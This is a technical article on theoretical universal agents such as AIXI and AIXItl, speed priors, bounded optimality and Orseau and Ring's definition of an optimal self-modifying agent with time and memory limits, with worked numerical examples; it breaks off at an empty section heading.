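# Self-modifying universal agents with limited memory and computation per step

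## Universal agents with unlimited memory and computation

A universal agent is a theoretical agent that learns to act well in any environment that a computer program could simulate. It starts with no knowledge of its particular environment and must learn from experience how to collect as much reward as possible. The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. No machine can run AIXI, because it has a perfect memory and unlimited time to calculate before each action. Much of the later research studies how much of AIXI's ability an agent can keep when its memory and computing time are limited.

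Limits on memory and computation affect self-modification, in which an agent chooses the program that will select its later actions. AIXI has unlimited memory and computation, so it has no computational reason to rewrite itself. An agent with a small memory and a deadline may have a strong reason to do so, but may also ruin itself in the process. Explaining this difference requires first describing the unlimited agent.

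### Actions, percepts and rewards

In each interaction step, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The reward is usually a number between 0 and 1. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a coin game. A player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result, and keeps the coins if the guess was right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money is the reward. The player should always guess one head if the coins are fair, but a good player will notice after a while if they are heavily biased and change the guess.

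The history is the complete sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, including those that never occur. An environment assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, represents the policy and the environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers) that exchange symbols over shared tapes, each with a private work tape.

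"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous, because rewards arrive at different times. For example, one agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. The first is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 steps, but the second is ahead by 936 to 900 after 1,000. The usual way to settle such comparisons is to multiply a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.95, Legg and Hutter calculate, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. An agent with this discount factor in effect plans about 20 steps ahead.

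Some papers use a utility function instead of reward. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), this function scores the history itself, and reward is the special case in which the score equals the last reward received. Since the score can also depend on the agent's own actions, a designer can use it to discourage tampering with the reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories and proves that an optimal policy still exists. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if events far enough in the future can change its value only slightly, which discounting guarantees.

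### The universal prior and AIXI

If the agent knew its environment, choosing the best policy would be a matter of calculation. It does not, so it needs a starting opinion about which environments are likely. AIXI takes this from the universal prior, which considers all computable environments and favours the simple ones. The complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and its weight is proportional to

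2^(−K(ν)).

Each extra bit of description length halves the weight. Legg and Hutter motivate this preference for shorter descriptions with a question from intelligence tests: what follows 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10, but the polynomial 2n⁴ − 20n³ + 70n² − 98n + 48 also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next. Since both rules fit the data, choosing between them requires another criterion, which here is brevity.

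Program length depends on the programming language, which is set by the choice of universal Turing machine. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, so theorists often treat the choice as irrelevant. However, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think it may matter in practice.

Adding up all environments, each multiplied by its weight, gives a single blended environment that the literature writes as ξ. AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward in ξ. At step k, after a given history, it chooses the action aₖ that attains the first maximum in

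max Σ max Σ … max Σ (γₖrₖ + … + γₘrₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

The maxima run over the agent's actions at steps k to m, and the sums run over the percepts that may follow them. The bracket contains the discounted rewards, and ξ gives the probability of the percepts e₁ to eₘ given the actions. One evaluates the expression from the inside out, first computing the discounted reward of each complete future and multiplying it by that future's probability. One then takes the best action at the last step, averages over the percepts that could precede it, takes the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the present. Finally, the horizon m goes to infinity. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) lists the conditions this requires: discount weights with a finite sum, bounded rewards, and finite sets of actions and percepts. Under these conditions an optimal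 policy exists.

Some computable environments stop producing percepts after a while, and ξ includes them because no algorithm can filter them out in advance. The probabilities ξ assigns to the next percept can therefore sum to less than 1, and the missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent dies. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. With discount weights that halve at each step, always taking the safe action has value 1 and always taking the risky one has value 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter also defend a different reading, in which the missing probability expresses ignorance about what comes next.

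### A worked example

In a simple example, there are only two candidate environments, A and B. The shortest program for A has 3 bits and the shortest for B has 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by their sum, 5/32, gives 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The agent can go left, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, or right, which gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A.

If one step remains, going left has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and going right has 0.2, so the agent goes left.

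Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0. It updates by multiplying each environment's weight by the probability that the environment assigned to the percept that occurred, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1. Environment A assigned this reward a probability of 0, so its weight falls to 0 and B's rises to 1. From then on, the agent goes right.

Evidence is usually less decisive than that. For example, the agent might see a light flash before the first choice, which happens with probability 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B. The products are then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which rescale to about 0.31 and 0.69. Going right is now the better choice, even though B has the longer program.

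With two steps left and no discounting, the nested maxima matter because the agent can choose its second action after seeing the result of the first. If it goes left first, then with probability 0.8 it earns 1 and can earn another 1 by going left again. With probability 0.2 it earns nothing, learns that it is in B, and earns 1 by going right. This plan is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, while starting with right is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. An agent that went left twice regardless of the first result would expect 1.6, so reacting to that result is worth 0.2. AIXI therefore has no separate rule for exploring, since the value of an action already includes the value of what the agent will learn from it.

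### How good is the best agent?

AIXI is optimal on average. Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter give an example in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn. The player gets the note by answering "yes" and loses it by answering "no", so any sensible player soon says yes every time. In the thirteenth round, unknown to the player, answering "yes" gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive.

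The same average serves as a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter score a policy π by its expected total reward V in each computable environment μ, weighted by simplicity:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The universal intelligence measure includes only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so it needs no discounting. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all others. A crude learner that keeps statistics on which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher. AIXI has the maximum score by construction. Like AIXI, the measure is incomputable, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

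The significance of this maximum is debatable. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it need not learn what other policies would have earned. Leike and Hutter note that it explores too little to overcome the bias of its prior, so its performance does not always approach the best possible, even in the long run. Υ also ignores computation time. It depends only on what the agent does, so an agent that needs a trillion years per action scores the same as a fast agent that takes the same actions.

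### What AIXI gets free

AIXI has the complete history at every step, however long it has grown, and finishes an unlimited computation before each action. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) observe that unlimited resources allow the agent to have a perfect memory of the whole interaction. In a companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), they write that if someone actually built the agent, it would compute forever and never act.

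Hutter deliberately assumed unlimited computation. Perfect chess is then trivial, but driving a car is not, because nobody has written down exactly what problem the driver has to solve. He meant AIXI to supply that definition, leaving the problem of limited computation for later.

No computable policy can be AIXI. Suppose one were. Then a program could run that policy inside an environment that gives reward 0 for as long as the agent follows the policy, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the prior. While AIXI follows its policy it receives 0, and its estimate of its future reward falls towards 0 and eventually below w. But deviating has an expected value of at least w, because an environment with at least that much weight would give reward 1 forever. The policy is therefore not optimal, so it cannot be AIXI.

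A program that cannot compute AIXI exactly might still approach it gradually. A function is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, even if the program never indicates when it has reached that answer. For example, whether a given program halts is limit computable: another program can guess "no", run the given program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess ends up right, but there is no general way to tell when. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as a minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate functions that are not limit computable.

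AIXI fails the test, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, first showed. One obstacle is ties. A program can approximate the values of two actions ever more closely, and if the values differ it will eventually see which is larger. If they are exactly equal, the approximations may keep changing places forever, and the recommended action changes with them. The other obstacle lay in Hutter's original definition of value, which counted only futures in which the interaction never ends. Under that definition an agent can prefer a tiny reward to a reward of 1 simply because the larger one comes just before the end. Leike and Hutter replaced it with a recursive definition that counts rewards as they arrive. (The negative result is firmest for the original definition. Under the recursive one, their proof covers optimal agents in certain other environments, and the lower bound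 they list for AIXI itself is weaker.)

Using the recursive definition, Leike and Hutter obtain a limit computable, ε-optimal version of AIXI with an infinite horizon. An ε-optimal agent falls short of the best achievable value by at most ε, which can be made as small as one likes. It needs each action's value only to within ε/2, so exact ties no longer matter. This version of AIXI is still far from a working program. Nobody can tell when its current answer has become good enough, and for one specially built universal machine, computing any policy within 1/9 of optimal is at least as hard as solving the halting problem.

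### Why rewriting itself gains AIXI nothing

In this framework, learning does not by itself change an agent's program. Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation and revises the table after every step. The agent's behaviour changes, often drastically, but the table is a product of the history, and the rule "build the table from the history, then take the action with the best entry" stays the same throughout. Everitt and colleagues therefore count Q-learning as a single policy with no self-modification. The two-step plan in the worked example is also a single policy that learns. The agent goes left, then left again after a reward or right after no reward, and this rule is fixed before the first move.

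A self-modifying agent might follow a policy π up to some history h and then replace it with π′. A third policy that agrees with π up to h and with π′ afterwards takes exactly the same actions without any self-modification, so it collects the same expected reward. Self-modification therefore can't improve on AIXI, which is already the best policy among those that don't modify themselves.

The argument assumes that percepts depend on what the agent does and not on what its code looks like, which Everitt and colleagues assume explicitly, and that computation time doesn't matter. They mention that a rewrite could be beneficial by making the agent compute faster while it behaves in essentially the same way, and for an agent with a deadline that may be the main reason to rewrite itself. AIXI has no deadline, so a faster version of itself is worth the same as the slow one. A rewrite could still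 do harm, but Everitt and colleagues show that an agent avoids this if it foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its present utility function.

When memory and computation are limited, the third policy may no longer be available, because it might be too long to store or too slow to run in time even though π and π′ each fit on the machine. Orseau and Ring express the restriction with two numbers. The time limit t is the number of machine operations the agent may perform in one interaction step. The memory limit l is the total number of bits available for its code and working memory, whereas in AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, l restricts only the length of programs. A growing history eventually exceeds any finite l, and a finite t means the agent must act before it has finished comparing its possible futures.

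## AIXItl: choosing among programs limited in length and time

A designer can make an agent meet a time limit by restricting either the environments it considers, excluding those that take too long to simulate, or the programs that may choose its actions. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter tried both approaches, found the first unsatisfactory, and based AIXItl on the second. At each interaction step, AIXItl runs every sufficiently short and fast program and follows the one with the highest justified estimate of expected reward.

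### Limiting the environments

The most direct approach keeps AIXI's formula and shrinks its prior. Hutter replaces the universal mixture ξ with

ξᵗˡ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)) · ρ,

where the sum includes only environments ρ whose program has a length ℓ(ρ) of at most l bits and computes its probabilities within t operations. The agent then plans with ξᵗˡ exactly as AIXI plans with ξ. This should work well if the real environment is in the sum or close to something in it. Hutter thinks many classification and optimisation problems qualify, but a game against a sophisticated opponent may not, and nor may the chemistry of biomolecules.

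Planning still requires a lot of computation. With 4 possible actions, 4 possible percepts and a horizon of 10 steps, there are 16^10 futures, or about a trillion. Evaluating each under every environment with l = 20 and t = 1,000 takes roughly 10^21 operations per interaction step.

Hutter's main objection is that the guarantee is weak, because it compares the agent with planners that know their environment and search it by brute force. In chess, the agent would beat any brute-force player that uses t operations per move, but would take about 2^l times as long. A brute-force player with a reasonable t is very poor at chess. The comparison leaves out useful programs, which reuse work from earlier moves. Hutter (2000) concludes in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that time-limited priors are suitable for predicting sequences but fail for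 agents.

A strict cut-off also treats an environment that needs t operations very differently from one that needs t + 1. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior of 2002 instead lowers the weight gradually as computing time grows. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it and propose a variant. In the variant, a program p with |p| bits that takes t(p, x) operations to output a sequence x contributes

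2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

to the probability of x. Doubling the computing time therefore costs as much as adding one bit. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 operations has the same weight as a 12-bit program that takes 256. In Schmidhuber's version, up to a constant factor, the numerator is 2^(−2|p|), so length counts double and the 10-bit program has four times the weight of the other.

These priors are used to predict sequences that the predictor cannot influence. Filan and colleagues prove that their variant learns any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. Over n symbols, its expected loss is at most on the order of √(n log n) greater than that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. On a deterministic sequence, it makes at most on the order of log n errors. Schmidhuber's prior has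 the same bound on deterministic sequences, but Filan and colleagues left open how well it performs on random ones.

Both priors are computable, but the known algorithms take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either one well. If one could, another polynomial-time program could generate a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the approximation gives the lower probability. A predictor using the approximation would be wrong every time, although it should make only about log n errors on such a sequence. So a predictor that succeeds on every polynomial-time sequence must take more than polynomial time. AIXItl has a similar problem with its own time limit.

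*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its prior gives less weight to models of the world that use more working memory. This penalty changes what the agent believes but does not make it practical, because BoMAI still has to simulate the entire world alongside many rival models of it.

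Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, sets no fixed limits on length and time. His agent considers only environments written in a language in which every program terminates, and calculates the value of each action digit by digit, to any precision. To avoid exact ties between actions, he adds random low-order digits to the prior, which makes the choice of action computable with probability 1. However, the agent has no deadline for choosing an action. Katayama also describes AIXItl's limits as limits on the environment, which fits ξᵗˡ better than the algorithm that Hutter called AIXItl.

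### Approximations that run

The first practical approximation of AIXI also restricted the environments. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced the two computationally demanding parts of AIXI's formula. Their agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, uses context tree weighting in place of the set of all computable environments. This method predicts each bit from a limited number of preceding bits and averages over many ways of doing so. The agent also samples possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from computer Go, instead of listing them all.

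The agent matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms on small problems such as mazes, noughts and crosses, and a simplified form of poker, and came close to optimal play with 0.1 to 12.6 seconds of search per step. In a version of Pac-Man where the player sees only part of the maze, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought the agent could not realistically cope with real images or sound, which would need far larger context trees and an impractical amount of experience. They also had to add random exploration, because searching far enough ahead to explore as AIXI does was intractable.

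*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that avoids the search and doesn't model its environment. It predicts how much reward will follow each action, given its own past behaviour, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee prove that it becomes ε-optimal in the long run if its hypotheses include the true distribution of its own returns. They also compared a computable version with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, simplified poker and a 4-by-4 grid, with eight runs of each. With the same limited computing time, AIQI did better on all three. MC-AIXI-CTW can play these games optimally, but only with orders of magnitude more computation.

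### How AIXItl selects a program

A candidate in AIXItl can be any program that reads the history and outputs an action, however it plans, and it can store information on its work tape between steps. If some program of l bits, using t operations per step, behaves intelligently enough for our purposes, an agent that runs every program within those limits will run that one too. Hutter compares this to the typing monkeys, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. The hard part is recognising the right output in limited time.

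The natural measure of a program p is V(p), the expected reward under ξ if p chooses all actions from now on. V(p) is incomputable, so Hutter has each candidate output a claimed value w, its estimate of V(p), along with its action. AIXItl follows the program with the largest w.

Without a check on w, the program that printed the largest number would win. Hutter therefore admits only programs for which there is a proof that w ≤ V(p) at every step and after every possible history. Such a program, which he calls a valid approximation, may underestimate its own value but never overestimates it.

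Since rewards are non-negative, a program that always outputs w = 0 is a valid but useless approximation. A much better program can approximate the best achievable value from below, stop after a fixed number of operations, and output its current estimate with the corresponding action. Hutter observes that such programs are provably valid, and that with enough time their estimates come arbitrarily close to the best achievable value.

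The algorithm has three parameters: l, t and a maximum proof length l_P. It begins with a setup phase.

1. Write out every binary string of length l_P and check whether it encodes a proof, in a fixed formal logic, that some program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs for which it finds a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If the program hasn't produced an output after t operations in some interaction step, stop it, set w = 0 and fill in an arbitrary action.

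It then repeats the following at each interaction step.

4. Run all the remaining programs on the actual history, each continuing from where it stopped in the previous step.
5. Find the program with the largest w and take its action.
6. Receive the new percept and add it to the history.

For example, suppose three programs remain. Program A outputs w = 4 but would earn 9 on average. Program B outputs w = 6 and would earn 6. Program C would earn 7 but runs out of time, so its w is 0. AIXItl takes B's action, although A would have earned more.

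The length and time limits apply only to the candidate programs. V(p) still averages over all computable environments, including those far too slow to simulate in t operations, whereas ξᵗˡ gives slow environments no weight. A program can take a slow environment into account without running it if it can use a proven bound on the rewards there.

### The optimality theorem and its costs

Hutter's theorem compares programs by their claimed values. Hutter calls p effectively more or equally intelligent than p′ if p's claimed value is at least as high as p′'s at every step and after every history. Many pairs of programs are not comparable. For example, if p has the higher claimed value in chess positions and p′ has the higher one in poker hands, neither ranks above the other.

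By the theorem, AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as any program p that has at most l bits, uses at most t operations per interaction step, and has a proof of validity no longer than l_P. The proof is that p is one of the candidates, and AIXItl always adopts the highest claimed value among them.

The costs are as follows:

- AIXItl's own program has a size of O(log(l · t · l_P)).
- The setup takes O(l_P² · 2^l_P) operations.
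- Each interaction step takes O(2^l · t) operations.

The notation O(…) leaves out constant factors. The program is short because it contains only a search procedure and three numbers. Setup takes a long time because it checks 2^l_P strings, using about l_P² operations for each. The time per step comes from running up to about 2^l programs for t operations each.

With l = 20 and t = 1,000, this is 2^20 × 1,000, or about a billion operations per interaction step, which an ordinary processor could do in about a second. However, a 20-bit program is shorter than three characters of text. With l = 100 and the same t, each step takes about 1.3 × 10^33 operations. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 40 million years to choose one action, even though 100 bits is only 12 or 13 characters.

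The setup is usually even slower, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Even with l_P = 200, which is very short for a proof, the setup takes about 6 × 10^64 operations before the agent can first act. Hutter concedes that this limits the practical significance of the time bound. He also expects that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality would be very difficult.

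### What the theorem leaves out

AIXItl exceeds the time limit it sets for its candidate programs, so it is not the best agent that can run within that limit. In the first example, it uses a billion operations per step, while the programs it is compared with use 1,000. The theorem doesn't compare it with a single well-written program that also uses a billion. If the whole agent has a fixed budget, allowing longer programs leaves less time for each one. With a billion operations per step, l = 20 leaves about 950 operations for each candidate, l = 25 about 30, and l = 29 fewer than two.

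Hutter wanted an agent that needs only t operations per step and is at least as intelligent as every other agent with that limit, but he suspects that none exists. The reason is similar to the one for speed priors, where a predictor that covers a whole class of sequences can't belong to that class.

AIXItl doesn't limit working memory either, since l restricts only program length. A program can fill up to t new cells of its work tape in each interaction step. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, the candidate programs together could fill a billion new cells per step, and AIXItl has to keep all of them so that the programs can continue where they stopped. It also has to store the growing history.

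A more basic problem is that the theorem is about claimed values, not rewards. Suppose that at step 1 program p claims 10 and would earn all 10 later if it stayed in control. At step 2 it needs more than t operations, so the timer sets its claimed value to 0, and AIXItl switches to program q, which claims 1 and earns 1. AIXItl's claimed value was 10 at the start, but it earns only 1. The proof of validity for p assumed that p would keep choosing the actions, but AIXItl can switch programs at any step.

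The same thing can happen without a timeout, since a valid program can claim much less at step 2 than it did at step 1. Hutter discusses the related problem that a program must be able to continue a strategy another program began. Taking over someone else's chess game in the middle is usually difficult, even for a stronger player, and it is better to wait for the next game. He expects little trouble when the environment consists of independent episodes. In a long task without natural breaks, the best program may never get to carry out the task from the beginning.

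AIXItl can also overlook a program that finds good actions quickly but needs an unreasonably long time to justify them with a high w, like program A in the example. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a program could produce good actions without any justification process. But he accepts that this justification might not yield a useful estimate of V(p). A skilled driver, for example, can usually give some reason for braking but cannot prove a lower bound on expected reward over all computable environments.

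AIXItl excludes other programs at the setup stage. A program may be a valid approximation even though no proof of this exists in the chosen logic, or the shortest proof may be longer than l_P. In either case, AIXItl never runs the program, however fast and capable it is. Raising l_P admits some of the programs with longer proofs, but each extra bit more than doubles the setup time.

These gaps need not close completely as all three limits grow. For an infinite horizon and Hutter's original definition of value, AIXItl's actions do not always settle on AIXI's. If they did, AIXI would be limit computable, because a program could keep raising the limits, and Leike and Hutter ruled this out. At most, one can hope that the chosen actions become nearly as good as AIXI's in this case. Hutter stated in a short paper in 2000 that AIXItl converges to the behaviour of AIXI, but in a 2003 article he wrote,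 with justified caution, that he expects this "in some sense".

### Switching programs without rewriting itself

AIXItl does not modify itself, although it may follow a different program at each step. The outer program, which runs the candidates and compares their claimed values, never changes, and the list of candidates is fixed. A program that has never had the highest claimed value still receives up to t operations at every step, because AIXItl cannot drop it and give the time to a more promising one. AIXItl also cannot replace its search with a faster method that it discovers.

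The outer program is also exempt from the limits it enforces. Hutter's framework places it outside the environment, so no event can interrupt or alter it. A physical AIXItl would not have this protection. Orseau and Ring's optimal agent within a budget, by contrast, must fit entirely inside its time and memory limits, and it can choose a completely new program for its next step.

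## The best self-modifying agent within a time and memory limit

Orseau and Ring's definition combines AIXI's universal prior with bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program its machine can run. Russell and Subramanian defined this idea precisely in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* in 1995, five years before AIXI appeared.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian separate the machine from the program. In each time step, the machine runs the program for a fixed time, which allows only a finite number of instructions, and then outputs an action. If the program has not chosen an action by then, the machine outputs a default, which may be no action or a repeat of the previous one. The program keeps its internal state, so it can continue its calculation in the next step. Its eventual action may therefore respond to an observation that is several steps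 old.

A way of acting is feasible on a machine if some program makes the machine output the right action at the right time. Computability is a weaker requirement, because the program only has to find the action eventually. For example, perfect chess is computable but not feasible on a personal computer under tournament rules, because a program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would eventually find the best move but would lose on time.

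A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility over all ways of acting, feasible or not. A bounded-optimal agent maximises it only over the programs p that machine M can run:

p* = arg max V(p, M).

Here V(p, M) is the expected utility of running p on M, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible, and "arg max" picks the program with the highest value. If M has 8 megabytes of memory, there are 2^(2^26) possible programs. Only a small fraction play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected tournament result. So some program always meets the standard, although nobody may know which one.

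Comparing whole programs also accounts for the time an agent spends deciding what to calculate, because that time affects the program's result. If the agent instead had to find the best sequence of calculations for each decision, the search would itself take time and would often be harder than the original decision. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) takes the same approach to resources that an agent constructs to help with later decisions, and counts the computation the agent needs to choose what to construct and keep.

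Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and finds an action worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If the agent must act after exactly 6 seconds, the best program runs the second procedure. But suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it falls, the agent takes the best action it has found so far. Running the first procedure and then the second is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, since the deadline falls between seconds 2 and 7 half the time and later 30% of the time. The third procedure alone is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. No program is worth more than 0.25, so the agent does best without the third procedure, even though that procedure finds the best action.

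They also simulated a machine that reads postcodes and must sort each letter before the next one arrives. At six letters per minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

### Allowing a constant factor

Exact bounded optimality can depend on trivial details, such as a single instruction that one program saves and another does not. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program p has it if, for some constant c, p does at least as well on a machine c times faster as any other program does on the original machine. The worst-case version compares each program's lowest value V* among environments of complexity n:

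V*(p, cM, n) ≥ V*(p′, M, n) for every program p′ and every n above some threshold.

A similar version uses a machine with c times as much memory. Russell and Subramanian would accept such a program unless c were enormous, as AIXItl's factor of 2^l usually is.

The extra speed lets one program handle many different deadlines. It runs a series of programs in order, where the first is best for a deadline of 1 second, the next for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. If the real deadline is T seconds, the first program in the series that allows for at least T seconds allows for less than 2T. That program and all the earlier ones take less than 4T seconds in total, so a machine four times faster finishes them all in time.

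With the three procedures above, the series starts with an empty program, runs the 2-second procedure twice and then runs the 7-second one. This takes 11 seconds on the original machine and 2.75 seconds on the faster one. The agent then has an action worth 0.7, whereas the two-procedure sequence on the original machine takes 7 seconds to find one worth 0.5.

In these examples, any learning happens before the agent starts work. Russell and Subramanian expect that an agent that learns as it works may have no lasting best form if its program is too small. It would have to plan for the shorter term and "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete".

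### Orseau and Ring's definition

Orseau and Ring think it reasonable to assume that bounded optimality was meant to cover programs that rewrite themselves. Their 2012 definition explicitly includes such programs and describes the machine by its limits of t operations per interaction step and l bits of memory.

At step k, the current program πₖ receives only the last observation, oₖ₋₁. It outputs an action aₖ and a successor πₖ₊₁, the program that will run at the next step. The program is stochastic, and πₖ(aₖ, πₖ₊₁ | oₖ₋₁) is the probability that it outputs this pair. Every program must finish within t operations, and its code and working memory must fit into l bits. If a program exceeds either limit, the machine outputs default values.

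Random choice can partly replace memory. For example, an agent might have to find out which of two buttons works, but lack the memory to record which one it pressed last. A fixed rule might make it press the same button forever, whereas if it chooses at random, it will eventually press both.

The value of a program πₖ after a history h is

V(πₖ, h) = Σ πₖ(aₖ, πₖ₊₁ | oₖ₋₁) · Σ ρ(oₖ | h aₖ) · [γₖ · u(h aₖ oₖ) + V(πₖ₊₁, h aₖ oₖ)].

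The terms have the following meanings:

- The first sum runs over all pairs of an action and a successor, each weighted by the probability that πₖ outputs it.
- The second sum runs over all observations that may follow. The prior ρ gives the probability of each one, given the history and the new action.
- u(h aₖ oₖ) is the utility, between 0 and 1, of the history up to and including this step.
- γₖ is the weight of step k. The weights of all steps add up to 1, so the total value also lies between 0 and 1.
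- V(πₖ₊₁, h aₖ oₖ) is the value of the successor after the extended history. One calculates it with the same formula, which brings in the next step, and so on.

The optimal agent starts with the program that has the highest value before anything has happened:

π* = arg max V(π₁, empty history),

where π₁ can be any program within the two limits.

The formula includes the whole history, even though the program does not receive it. Both the environment's next observation and the utility can depend on all of that history. However, ρ does not depend on the agent's code, so the environment cannot read or change the agent. Orseau and Ring drop this restriction in their later, embedded definitions.

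For ρ, they suggest a universal prior that also accounts for everything relevant the designers know. An accurate model of the real world would also work, but they think expecting one is unrealistic.

AIXI's formula has a maximum at every step, while this definition has only one, at the beginning, when the designer chooses π₁. The rest follows from the program, the observations and chance. If π₁ chooses a bad successor, nothing in the definition corrects the mistake, so the value of π₁ is lower.

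### Learning as self-modification

A program that outputs an exact copy of itself as its successor keeps no memory of the past, because the copy receives only the next observation. Anything the agent will need later must therefore be in the successor. Orseau and Ring mention a successor that is nearly the same as the current program but has the last observation written in it, so in this framework even storing an observation is a self-modification.

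The same applies to all learning. Everitt and colleagues treat a Q-learning agent as a single unchanging policy. In this framework, the agent outputs a successor with a different table of Q-values whenever it revises an entry. The agent behaves identically in both frameworks, but only this one counts the table toward the agent's memory limit.

Hibbard (2014) proves in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent with the whole history and adequate resources, like AIXI, never modifies itself if it accepts only strict improvements to its program.

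Hibbard makes one exception, for the agent's model of its environment. The agent cannot use its present model to look ahead and judge whether a different model would be more accurate. It has to learn a better one from past observations, and Hibbard treats this updating as part of the agent's definition rather than as a choice. Orseau and Ring's definition gives updating no special status. If the agent has a model of the world, the model takes up some of the l bits, and the program's rules determine whether the successor keeps, revises or deletes it. The value V depends only on the resulting utility, so an inaccurate model that leads to good actions is worth more than an accurate one that takes up too much space.

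Writing the successor also takes time. If t = 1,000 and a program uses 400 operations to revise its data, it has 600 left to choose an action. The best program may therefore ignore many observations it could have learned from.

A fixed memory limit has one statistical advantage. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) shows when a self-modifying learner is still guaranteed to generalise well, given enough examples from any distribution. The guarantee holds if and only if there is a common limit on the capacity of all the predictors the learner could turn itself into, where capacity is roughly the variety of patterns they can fit. With l bits of memory there are only finitely many such predictors, so this limit always exists. The learner may still need more examples than it can store at once.

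### The designer's choice

Orseau and Ring note that their definition is uncomputable but that its solution is a computable agent. No algorithm can calculate V exactly in general, because V contains the universal prior. The solution is computable because every candidate is an ordinary program that finishes each step within t operations. There are finitely many candidates, so one must have the highest value. A designer might find it by luck but would have no general way to confirm that it is the best.

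AIXI would have to perform the uncomputable calculation itself. Here, the designer does all the difficult work of choosing the program before the agent starts. That program may be a short list of rules that never calculates an expected value or compares two successors.

The definition also avoids a puzzle about self-reference. An agent that predicts the results of its actions may have to predict its own later calculations, including any predictions they contain. Orseau and Ring discuss this puzzle for their embedded agents. Their answer, which also applies here, is to evaluate each program by its results and choose the best, whether or not it reasons about itself. The best program will reason about itself if doing so improves its results enough to justify the operations used.

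Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, reply that an agent that takes over the designer's job faces the same question as the designer did when it tries to choose its next version well. It would have to convince itself that its future versions, which may be at least as powerful as it is, will behave well. Logic limits how far any system can reason about itself in this way, which causes difficulties for agents such as the Gödel machine that rewrite themselves only after a proof. Orseau and Ring's definition identifies the best program without explaining how that program could choose its successors well.

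### Illustration: remembering two bits

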